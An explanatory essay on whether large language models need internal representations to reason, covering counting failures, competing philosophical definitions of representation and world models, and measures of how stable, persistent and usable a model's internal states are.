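# Whether large language models need internal representations to reason, and what counts as a reliable one

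## What is the dispute about?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. These models now write software and prove theorems, but they also make mistakes on problems that look easy. Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model gets a reasoning problem wrong. Some conclude that the model never formed an internal representation of the problem. By this they mean that nothing inside the model stood for parts of the problem, such as the pieces on a board or the items in a list, in a form that later steps could use. Others think that the mistake doesn't show this, or that reasoning doesn't require such representations.

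A counting experiment illustrates the dispute. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small language models the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how often it appeared. Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters (the numbers set during training), output 8. The larger Llama-3.2-3B output 14. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B also output 8, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Yet Llama-3.2-1B counted ten *different* words correctly, and Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly when commas separated the apples.

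The simplest explanation is that the failing models keep no count. Another is that the count is in the network, but the computation that picks the answer does not use it. Venkatesh favours this explanation, having found that a simple statistical readout can recover the right number from the internals of models that output the wrong one. A third is that the failure may have little to do with counting and come from something like the layout of the list, which would fit the effect of the commas. It is also unclear that a count needs to be inside the network at all. A model might write out a running tally, as people tick off items on paper when they lose track of a long list, but the models here were told to give only the integer, which ruled that out.

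### From text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its one basic operation is to predict the next token from the ones so far. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates the range of this operation with an invented language of 17 symbols. Each sentence in it lists the starting position of a sliding-tile puzzle and then the moves that solve it, so a model that continues the sentence is in effect choosing moves. In this case, the dispute is over whether the model would need an internal representation of the board to choose them well.

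Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that consists of a stack of layers. When Llama-3.2-1B processes the apple prompt, it first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers. At this stage all ten apples have the same vector, which contains no information about how many there are. The vectors then pass through 16 layers, each of which performs two steps at every position in the text. An attention step fetches information from earlier positions, so the vector at the eighth apple can pick up information about the seven before it. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for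 every token in the vocabulary, and in Venkatesh's experiment the token with the highest score became the output. One run from input tokens to prediction is called a forward pass.

Venkatesh converted the final position's vector into a prediction after each layer, as if that layer were the last. Through layer 12, the top prediction was not a number. At layer 13, numbers became the leading predictions, with the number 12 ranked first. The MLP in layer 14 then made 8 the top prediction, and it remained so in later layers.

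A network's internal states, or activations, are the numbers it computes between input and output. Every forward pass produces many of them, and the term is deliberately neutral about whether any of them represents anything. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses, or can use, because of that information. People disagree about how much weight to give to use. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that people in machine learning commonly call a hidden layer's activity a "representation of" the input simply because it carries information about the input. By that standard every working language model has representations, so anyone who says they are missing must mean something stronger by the word.

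Internal states also outlast the step that produced them. For every layer, the software stores the part of each token's state that attention will need later. Attention at a new token reads from this store, so the model does not process the earlier tokens again. A result computed at the fifth apple therefore stays available as long as that text remains in the context window.

However, each layer at the new position can read only what earlier positions had computed before that layer, a limit that matters for reasoning. If layer 14 of a 16-layer network produces a result, later tokens can read it only from layer 15 onwards, when there are almost no layers left to use it.

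A model can get around this by writing the result down. Each token it outputs enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses theoretical work showing that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single forward pass, and that each extra token they write extends what they can compute. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the practice began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Models did better at simple logic and arithmetic when users showed them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write long chains without such prompting.

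### The inference and its critics

If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion by steps that follow from one another, the argument from wrong answers to missing representations runs like this:

1. Reasoning needs stable representations that later computation can use.
2. A system that had such representations of a problem would solve it.
3. This system fails to solve it.
4. So this system lacks them.

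Researchers seldom write this argument out in full, but a compressed form appears in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026). The paper observes that researchers typically assess reasoning by examining outputs. It also reports that many researchers attribute models' inconsistent moral judgements to a lack of robust internal representations of ethical principles. Some of those researchers may have other grounds for this diagnosis, but inferring it from the inconsistent judgements alone requires premise 2.

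The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 makes a missing representation a reason to deny that the system can reason, so someone who rejects premise 1 can accept the conclusion and still hold that the system can reason. Someone who rejects premise 2 thinks the conclusion has no support, whether or not reasoning requires representations.

Premise 2, that a system with the right representations would succeed, looks doubtful. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a traveller who uses a good map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way and reliably gets lost. A defender of the argument can revise the premise to say that a system would succeed if it had the right representations *and used them properly*. But then failure shows only that the system lacked the right representations or misused them, without showing which.

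The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to accepting the argument as it stands. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of things in some part of the world, and argues from failures such as illegal chess moves that language models never form them. He sets a demanding standard by comparing language models with a conventional chess program, which keeps an explicit record of which piece is on which square that its programmers can point to.

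In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave some models long sequences of unrelated words whose order followed a hidden layout, such as a grid. The models' internal states came to mirror that layout, but the models did badly on simple tasks that depended on it. Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal part in the response there, and inert if, for example, researchers can decode it but it plays no such part. They claim that these representations were largely inert.

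An inert representation, which the system cannot use, is a counterexample to premise 2 if it counts as a representation. If a state must be usable to count, the same finding supports the conclusion, because the system lacks a usable representation. Marcus therefore disagrees with Lepori and colleagues partly over the definition of a representation. The rest of the disagreement affects how to repair a model. A missing representation calls for better training or a different architecture, as Venkatesh points out, whereas an unused one calls for finding the part of the network that prevents its use.

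Millière and Rathkopf object to premise 2 on more general grounds. They borrow cognitive science's distinction between competence (what a system can do under ideal conditions) and performance (what it does on a given test), and describe several reasons a language model's performance can fall short of its competence. The test may make demands unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. The model may have too little computation available before it must answer. Or a second mechanism in the same network may interfere with the one that would have worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that passing a single test proves no more than failing one.

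Millière and Rathkopf's position overlaps with that of Lepori and colleagues. If a late MLP overrides a correct count, it is true both that the model failed to use the count and that something interfered. The two positions differ on what should happen once the interference is removed. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, the model should then answer correctly, as Llama-3.2-3B does when the apples in its prompt are separated by commas. Lepori and colleagues tried longer sequences and, in one task, added examples of successful completions, but the models still struggled. This is some evidence that the models have a more general weakness in using what they encode, though an obstacle that nobody thought to remove could also explain the result.

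Some reject Premise 1, following the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that intelligent behaviour can arise without a central model of the world. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, judged the approach promising for "full-blown intelligent agents". Brooks was thinking of robots, but a language model might work in a similar way. Its attention can return to the text at every step, so perhaps it can retrieve information again as needed without keeping a running record.

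### Consciousness and understanding

The dispute does not depend on whether language models are conscious. Yetman writes that representations, in the relevant sense, need not be conscious or open to introspection. Standard examples in cognitive science, such as cognitive maps and feature detectors, operate outside awareness. Müller also separates the two questions, reaching a favourable conclusion about intelligence without representation but explicitly excluding conscious agents from it.

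Whether models understand language is also a separate question. Yetman argues that representations drive some of what language models do, but takes no position on whether those representations amount to beliefs or knowledge, or help the models understand anything. Someone could accept that Llama-3.2-1B accurately represents the number of apples and still deny that it knows what an apple is, or could think that it understands the word but failed to keep an accurate count.

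### Strong models that fail easy questions

Language models are not plainly bad at reasoning, which complicates the argument. In August 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discussed ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI had just solved. One result was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which Gowers, a mathematician, described as settling one of the most important open questions in group theory. Anyone who claims that these systems cannot reason at all has to explain such results.

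Models of the same generation still get simple things wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it attempts each variant four times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed this for 92.4% of the families and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%, although both scored 100% when one right answer in sixteen was enough.

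Those figures are weak evidence of how often models get easy questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had already got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, which have less to do with reasoning. The human volunteers made mistakes too, and nobody concludes from a volunteer's mistake that the volunteer had no representation of the mugs. The volunteers saw one question per family and answered 90.8% correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly in single attempts across the whole test.

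Kelly and colleagues reason that if a model lacked an ability, then when it failed one variant of a question it should tend to fail the others too, but they found only a weak link. Among the twelve best models, most of the families with any failure (61% to 85%, depending on the model) had failures on just one of the four variants. This is evidence against a wholesale lack of the relevant abilities. It is less of a problem for Marcus, who asks for *stable* representations, because a representation that came and went with small changes in the question would produce much the same pattern.

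A few of the failures resemble the apple case and are visible in the model's written steps. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, nearly all of them from smaller models. In 42 of these, the written steps reached the correct result, but the model then gave a different final answer.

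## When does an internal state count as a representation?

Lepori and colleagues found internal states that mirrored a hidden layout but had little effect on the models' answers. The definition of "representation" determines whether those models had representations of the layout and failed to use them, or had none. The main definitions differ in whether they require the system to use the state and whether they mention the possibility of error. Both differences affect what we can conclude from a wrong answer.

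### The loose usage

In machine learning, "representation" often just means "intermediate activation", as Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complained in 2017 that this usage makes the representational theory of mind, the view that minds work by processing representations, "utterly vacuous". If anything on the causal path from input to output is a representation, the theory amounts only to the claim that something inside the system affects its output, which nobody denies.

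The loose sense is mostly adequate for engineering, but some conclusions require a stricter one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on these grounds. This 2024 proposal holds that large models of different kinds are converging on a shared picture of reality. Its evidence is that when one model's states for two inputs are similar, another model's states for the same inputs tend to be similar too. Landau and Keren reply that this shows the models organise their inputs alike, but not what their states represent. It is easy to make the same mistake about reasoning. A researcher who decodes the position of a chess piece from a model's states has found a representation in the loose sense, but readers may conclude that the model uses an internal board to reason.

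### Carrying information

*Use and usability* sorts the ways researchers use the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information about something. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use it. The paper does not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

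A state carries information about a feature if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here R is the state and z is the feature. H(z) is the entropy of z, the average uncertainty about z before observing R, and H(z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after observing R.

Suppose the feature is whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and half the sentences have plural subjects. The uncertainty is then one bit, the same as for a fair coin. Suppose also that the state takes one of two values and matches the feature 90% of the time, for singular and plural subjects alike. Someone who sees the state still faces a 10% chance of error, so the remaining uncertainty is:

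H(z | R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information. It would carry none if it matched half the time, and one bit if it always matched.

Mutual information describes how states vary over many inputs. As Harding points out, a single activation vector has no mutual information with anything because it doesn't vary. So the claim that a model represents grammatical number is about its states across many sentences, whereas a wrong answer involves its state on just one.

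Level 1 is so permissive that a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Mutual information is also symmetric, so by this measure alone a fire represents its smoke as much as the smoke represents the fire. In the apple prompt, ten identical vectors enter the first layer, and their number alone determines the number of apples. The model therefore represents the count at Level 1 before any layer has processed the input. Someone who says that a failing model lacks a representation of the count can hardly mean a Level 1 representation.

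Level 1 also cannot distinguish correct representation from misrepresentation. *Use and usability* compares a person with normal sight to one whose glasses flip the visual image. The second person reaches left for things that are on the right, at least at first, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about the scene. Similarly, under the formula, a state that matches the feature only 10% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, because an observer can reverse the reading and be right 90% of the time. Mutual information measures how well an observer *could* predict the feature from the state, regardless of whether the system itself reads the state correctly.

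### Usable and used

At Level 2, whether a state counts as a representation also depends on the system that has to read it. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain must process them much further before the identity is easy to read. Similarly, an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone with the key. A network layer can't add information about the input, but it can make that information easier to use. In the apples example, that would mean putting what ten separate vectors jointly determine into one vector at the position where the model must answer.

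Usability also depends on where the information is. *Use and usability* does not treat a state as usable by a part of the system that it cannot influence in time. For example, a count that first appears near the top of a transformer comes too late for earlier layers to use, however good its format.

Researchers usually check for usable information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature from a model's internal states. They assume that the next layer could also read whatever a simple probe can. The result depends on which probe and which task the researcher chooses. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for the way through, unless the rat might climb out.

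A probe can sometimes read information from a network's internal state that the network itself doesn't use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its states whether each square was black, white or empty. In principle, though, the network might have stored only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to work out the board. Or the network might represent the board in one way while the probe picked up some other trace of it that the network doesn't use. Researchers therefore also change the state and check whether the network's moves change to match. When they did this with Othello-GPT, the moves changed as expected.

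At Level 3, only states with such effects count. If many brain cells carry information about the direction in which some dots are moving, but only some of those cells influence the person's judgement, only the cells that influence it represent the direction. The effect need not show up immediately in behaviour. A state that feeds a memory still counts even if the memory is never needed, because the memory system has used the state. Level 3 excludes states that would become useful only after more learning. For example, someone may memorise a foreign phrase by its sound, but the stored phrase can't guide a reply until they learn the language.

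Researchers sometimes think about representations differently from how they write about them in papers. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some people said they thought about representations in terms of their effects but published claims only about usable information, and nobody reported the reverse.

### What makes a state wrong

Requiring that the system use the state does not fully explain how a representation can be wrong either. Suppose a state that normally responds to horses also responds to a cow seen at night, and that it drives the same behaviour both times. We could say that the state represents horses and was wrong about the cow, or that it represents "horse, or cow at night" and was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it arises for any account on which a state represents whatever tends to cause it.

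A popular account of how a state can misrepresent appeals to its function. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why natural selection preserved them. A heart that stops pumping has therefore malfunctioned. Likewise, a state may have the function of indicating horses, in which case it misrepresents when a cow sets it off. Landau and Keren describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of this view, in which functions can come from learning as well as evolution. That matters for language models, whose states get their roles from training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think some such standard is indispensable. On their view, showing that a state carries information and affects the output establishes only that it is part of a causal chain, not that it can be mistaken.

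Whether a model's output is an error depends on what training selected for. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Initial training rewards prediction, while later training on human ratings may reward true answers, so the same output can be an error relative to one stage and not the other.

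Not everyone thinks function is needed. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, presents the functional approach to interpretability researchers as one way to account for error, though one of its two speakers is not convinced it is the right one. A commenter replied that a horse-state triggered by a cow misrepresents the cow if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. This standard of error doesn't require a history of selection. It also suits language models fairly well, since an early state that leads a model to predict the wrong continuation would count as a misrepresentation.

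### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

Harding builds the possibility of error into the account itself. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation in the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

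The last criterion separates two easily confused explanations for a model's error: the model lacks a representation, or it has one that is wrong in this case. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT's states may carry no information about parts of speech, in which case it has no representation of them. Or they may generally carry this information, but in this sentence the state for "waltzes" has the value for a verb. BERT then has a representation of parts of speech that is wrong here, and changing only that state to the value for a noun should improve the answer.

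Yetman offers four conditions. An internal state R of a system represents a feature if:

- **Information:** R carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can exploit that information, in the sense that its behaviour towards the feature can depend on R in a way that fits what R is about.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances do not upset.
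- **Role:** R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A street map illustrates what the conditions exclude. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because what a traveller does with the map has nothing to do with ink.

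Yetman deliberately leaves out a condition about misrepresentation. Harding included one because an account of representation should help to explain failures as well as successes. In the paper's first version, Harding (2023) wrote that "it is precisely misrepresentation" that explains why a model fails on a given input. Yetman thinks this ties accuracy too closely to success. A traveller who reliably gets lost by reading a good map of Toronto the wrong way round has an accurate representation and still fails. A driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do perfectly well by keeping to them. If representing something meant succeeding, the lost traveller would have no map, which Yetman calls "obviously false".

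These examples work well against the claim that misrepresentation explains failure, but Harding drops that claim in the later version of the paper, which describes misrepresentation as only "one source of failure". The examples are weaker against the criterion itself, which requires only that a state *could* be wrong. A map of Toronto can be wrong regardless of how well anyone reads it. Yetman also objects that knowledge is a kind of representation and cannot be false, but Harding's criteria apply to parts of a system, such as the activations in one layer, and not to what a person knows.

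A regular pattern in a model's errors may even be evidence that it has a representation. A lost traveller who holds a map the wrong way round will make the same kind of mistake repeatedly because they are following the map, while one without a map would wander. This comparison matters more for the argument from wrong answers than for the definition of a representation.

The example is harder to apply to networks. A printed map has conventions that hold whether or not the traveller follows them, so a traveller who misreads it is clearly at fault. A network has no such conventions. If every later layer always treated a certain state as meaning "left", it would be hard to argue that the state meant "right" and that the layers were misreading it. Something else has to fix what the state means, such as its function or the way the network uses it in other tasks. The clearest case of misuse would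 be a model that uses a count correctly in one kind of prompt and overrides the same count in another.

Writers use "misrepresentation" in different ways, which causes some confusion. *Use and usability* describes misuse as another kind of misrepresentation. The visual system of the person with the flipping glasses preserves the relevant information, but that information leads to the wrong reach, so on this view the person misrepresents the object's position. Yetman would say that a good map is still an accurate representation when someone misreads it. People who disagree about the word can still agree on what went wrong, and it is usually clearer to say whether the state had the wrong value or later computation mishandled the right one.

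Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a representation is relative to a task. Suppose a model uses its record of a hidden layout to continue a sequence of words, but does not use it to answer a question about the layout. For Harding, the record is a representation for the first task but not the second. Yetman thinks a representation should not be tied to one task, because attributing a map of a city to someone should help explain how they get from any point in the city to any other. On this view, if the record supports any robust behaviour, the model has a representation of the layout but fails to use it for the question. Lepori and colleagues' term "deployable" is closer to Harding's view, since a representation is deployable or inert only in a given context.

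Neither account gives a way to show that a state is not a representation. Yetman's conditions are jointly sufficient, but Yetman takes no position on whether each is necessary, so a state that fails some of them might still be a representation. Harding calls the criteria "building blocks" for a theory, although researchers might in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. In the apple experiment, Llama-3.2-3B miscounted until commas separated the words, so its counting was not robust. Even if no state in the model met Yetman's behaviour condition, the model might still have a representation of the count.

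### World models

Critics such as Marcus often say that language models lack a world model. People use this term even more loosely than "representation". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a definition that researchers can test by experiment. Roughly, a network's state contains a world model if a simple function maps the state to a simplified version of the process that produced the data.

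Their example is a network that other researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was positive or negative. The world here is the reviewers and their feelings, and the data are the reviews they wrote. The simplified image of the world keeps just one thing, the writer's sentiment. There are two ways to get from the world to this image. A person can judge the writer's sentiment directly. Or the writer can produce a review, the network can process it, and someone can read off the value of the neuron. The neuron is a world model if the two routes agree, at least approximately:

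φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The state of the world is w, and α turns it into data. The early part of the network, f₁, turns the data into an internal state, and g reads the model from that state. The function φ maps w directly to a simplified version of the world. Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise g could compute the model itself, and almost any state would contain a model of anything the data determined.

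The definition concerns how a network works, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but Li and colleagues would not say it had a model of the game.

They add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have extracted it from the raw input. Counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough model of geography, so finding city locations in a language model's states doesn't by itself show that the network learned them. A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could extract it from the output. For example, a representation of sentiment isn't emergent in a network whose task is to report the sentiment of reviews, because the output already contains it.

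Finally, a world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network does. The network wrote negative reviews when the 2017 researchers fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, so this world model is causal but incomplete. Li and colleagues also describe a hypothetical network that contains a world model by the basic definition, but not a causal one. Its state has two parts, one of which contains an excellent world model, but the later layers read only the other part.

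This definition requires less than Marcus does. It covers only the present state of the world, not how actions change it, whereas Marcus wants a persistent model that the system can update. A network that accurately represented the board after each move would meet Li and colleagues' definition, but this wouldn't show that it keeps a single record and revises it. A positive result under their definition therefore doesn't refute Marcus.

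### Sharing a structure with the world

Another family of accounts, which includes part of Shea's theory, starts from resemblance rather than information. A set of internal states has a *structural correspondence* with a set of things in the world if one can pair them up so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. The states Lepori and colleagues found in language models corresponded to the hidden layout in a similar way.

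Correspondences are easy to find, as Williams explains, because with enough states to choose from, some set of them will mirror almost anything. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids. So defenders of this approach add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this into two requirements.

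One condition is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the relations among the states. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours might mirror something in the world, but they would not represent it, because nothing in the brain reacts to them. Language models seem to respond to some relations among their states. In an experiment that Williams describes, researchers extracted the vector that a model added when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the model's state for China tended to produce "Beijing". Such interventions had no effect in 37% of cases.

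The other requirement is that the system's success must depend on how good the correspondence is. With language models, it can be hard to tell which correspondence success depends on. In some models, the states for colour words mirror the similarities among colours, but so does the way people use those words. The models' success may depend on the correspondence with word use, with the match to real colours as a side effect.

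Because this approach refers to success, it gives failure more weight than Yetman does. An occasional wrong answer doesn't rule out a representation, since a correspondence can still explain why a system usually succeeds. But if a system never succeeded at anything by relying on a structure, the structure would not be a representation, however exactly it mirrored the world. This is hard to establish in practice, because a language model that fails at one reasoning task may still use the same structure to predict ordinary text, which language models do very well.

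### Is it only a way of talking?

Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about which states are *really* representations. They regard talk of representations as a useful way for scientists to describe complicated systems. For example, Yetman notes that saying a squirrel represents the location of a bird feeder gives a single explanation of how it gets there along different routes, whereas a purely physical account would have to treat each route separately.

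*Use and usability* partly supports this view. It argues that there is little point in asking which of several legitimate notions of representation is the real one, but that it still makes sense to ask whether a system has the structure a particular notion attributes to it. A researcher can therefore test whether the number of apples is decodable from a model and whether the model's answer depends on it, without saying whether the model "really" represents that number.

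Harding describes, but does not endorse, the more radical possibility that representational explanations of language models are mistaken. There would be vectors and arithmetic at one level and a pattern of inputs and outputs at another, with no representations in between. This would be a problem for both sides of the dispute about reasoning, because representations could not explain why some models succeed, and so a missing representation could not explain why others fail.

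On the milder view, whether to call a state a representation depends partly on what someone wants to explain. A state that a model never uses cannot help explain its answers. It may still interest an engineer who wants to retrain the model, because a new component can use information that the original network ignored.

Suppose a simple probe can read the number of apples from one layer of a model, but nothing later in the model uses that number in any task.

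| Account | Is the state a representation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loose machine-learning usage | Yes | Every internal state is one |
| *Use and usability*, Level 1 | Yes | It carries information about the count |
| *Use and usability*, Level 2 | Yes, if a simple probe is a fair stand-in for what the model could read | The count is relevant to the task and in a usable format |
| *Use and usability*, Level 3 | No | It has no effect on later computation |
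| Harding | No, if one treats the criteria as necessary | It fails the use criterion for every task |
| Yetman | Not established | It fails the behaviour and role conditions, which may not be necessary |
| Li and colleagues | It contains a world model, but not a causal one | A simple function recovers the count, but the output does not depend on it |
| Structural correspondence (Williams) | No | The system does not exploit any correspondence it has |
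| Representation as a useful description | Depends on the purpose | It explains none of the model's answers but could help someone retrain the model |

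## What makes a representation reliable?

A state can represent something poorly. An old map of Toronto still represents the city, but it lacks the streets built since it was drawn. Critics of language models usually want representations to be reliable as well, but "reliable" covers several properties, and a representation can have some of them without the others.

Marcus asks for representations that are "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date)". One of his examples is an ant that tracks its position as it wanders so that it can go directly home. The ant's estimate changes with every step, so "stable" must refer to the code, meaning which internal state stands for which position, rather than to the value. If the code changed halfway through the walk and whatever steers the ant home still used the old one, the ant would set off in the wrong direction even with a correct estimate.

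It helps to separate five properties. Suppose a model reads a story in which Anna puts a key in a drawer, and researchers train a probe to read the key's location from the model's internal states.

| Property | What it requires | A measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state has the right value for the present input | The probe gives the right location in stories outside its training set |
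| Stability | The value stays the same when only the wording or the surrounding text changes | The reading is still "drawer" when the story is in French |
| Persistence | The value lasts until the system needs it | The reading is still "drawer" after ten pages about something else |
| Correct updating | The value changes when the facts change, and to the right thing | When Ben moves the key to a shelf, the reading becomes "shelf", and readings for other objects stay put |
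| Availability | Tasks other than the one that produced the state can use it | Editing the state from "drawer" to "shelf" changes the answers to several different questions about the key |

Marcus's definition covers stability, persistence and updating. He is less strict about accuracy, since he accepts that world models contain errors and leave things out, though "ideally up-to-date" implies some accuracy. The definition doesn't mention availability, but he assumes it in his examples, such as a database of addresses that any program with access can use for any purpose.

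Other definitions do mention availability. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes one that requires a world model to "support relevant behaviors". Mitchell also describes computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale, which ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows the planets' future positions relative to one another. Only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. On this scale, availability is a matter of degree, and it also depends on how much work the user has to do to get an answer.

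### Measuring stability and persistence

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured stability in 16 language models. They varied the wording, format, surrounding text and language of 4,411 factual and mathematical questions without changing the right answers. For each version, they recorded the residual stream at the last token before the model began to answer.

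A change such as translation tends to shift a model's internal states in a similar way for all questions, so researchers estimated this shared shift and removed it. This kind of correction matters because context alone can have a large effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context to only the true statements or only the false ones made the vector separating true from false in a Llama model 1.27 to 1.89 times as long as it was with no added context.

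Shi and colleagues then divided each question's remaining displacement by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind. If *d* is the result, the stability score is:

stability = 1 / (1 + *d*)

A score of 1 would mean rewording had no effect beyond the shared shift. A score of 0.5 means rewording moved the state as far as the typical distance between two different facts.

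On factual questions, nine of the 16 models averaged below 0.5. One of them, OLMo-2-32B, scored 0.44 but still gave the right answer about 90% of the time. Much of the movement was probably in directions that don't affect the answer.

Within a single model, more stable internal states were associated with more accurate answers. Shi and colleagues took the questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in their original form and reworded them in a way they hadn't used to calculate the stability score. The model then answered 83.8% of the more stable questions correctly, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. This correlation doesn't show that stability improves accuracy, because obscure facts may both have less stable states and be easier to get wrong.

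*Persistence* is harder to study from the inside, and some of the evidence comes from outputs. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) tested four open-weight models on problems that required them to respect a set of constraints over several turns. It separates contradiction from "drift", in which an answer is possible in itself but ignores something settled earlier. For example, a user rules out Monday at the start, and six turns later the model proposes a Monday meeting that meets every other requirement. Once the models received structured feedback on their mistakes, nearly all the remaining errors were drift. Accuracy also fell steeply as conversations got longer, even for the strongest model. Outputs can't show whether the record of "not Monday" had faded or was intact but unused, so a failure like this could be one of persistence or of availability.

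### Deployable, flexibly deployable and inert

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* if it plays a causal part in one particular response, and *inert* if it does not. They call it *flexibly deployable* if it also plays a causal part in situations other than the one in which the model formed it.

In the story about the key, the model might use its record of the location only to predict the next sentence. The record would be deployable, but not flexibly, and the model would not use it when asked where to find the key. Lepori and colleagues think they found roughly this pattern with hidden layouts.

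A state can be deployable and still lead to a wrong answer, as when it encodes "shelf" while the key is in the drawer and the model answers "shelf" because of it. The definition of "flexibly deployable" also sets no minimum number of other contexts. A state that helped with one new task and had no effect on fifty others would seem to qualify, so it is more informative to report which tasks the model can use the state for than to apply the label.

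### Standards for beliefs

Much of the work on reliability concerns internal representations of whether a statement is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that such a representation should meet, to a reasonable degree, to count as a belief.

*Accuracy* means that the marker is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer correctly, such as where cities are but not whether people have free will. *Coherence* means that the marker's values are logically consistent, that sentences with the same meaning get the same value, and that the marker works for compound sentences. *Uniformity* means that one method of reading the marker works across different subjects. *Use* means that the model relies on the marker when it produces text, as one relies on a belief.

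A statement and its negation show why accuracy isn't enough. Let *p* be the probability of truth that a probe reads for "Paris is the capital of France", and *q* the probability it reads for "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence requires:

*p* + *q* = 1

If a probe gives a sentence a 0.95 probability of being true, it should give the sentence's negation 0.05. But suppose the probe has learned to detect whether a sentence pairs a country with its capital, rather than whether it is true. It then gives 0.95 to both sentences, and the probabilities sum to 1.9 instead of 1. A test without negations would not reveal the problem. If the test included every sentence's negation, the probe would get exactly one of each pair right and score 50%.

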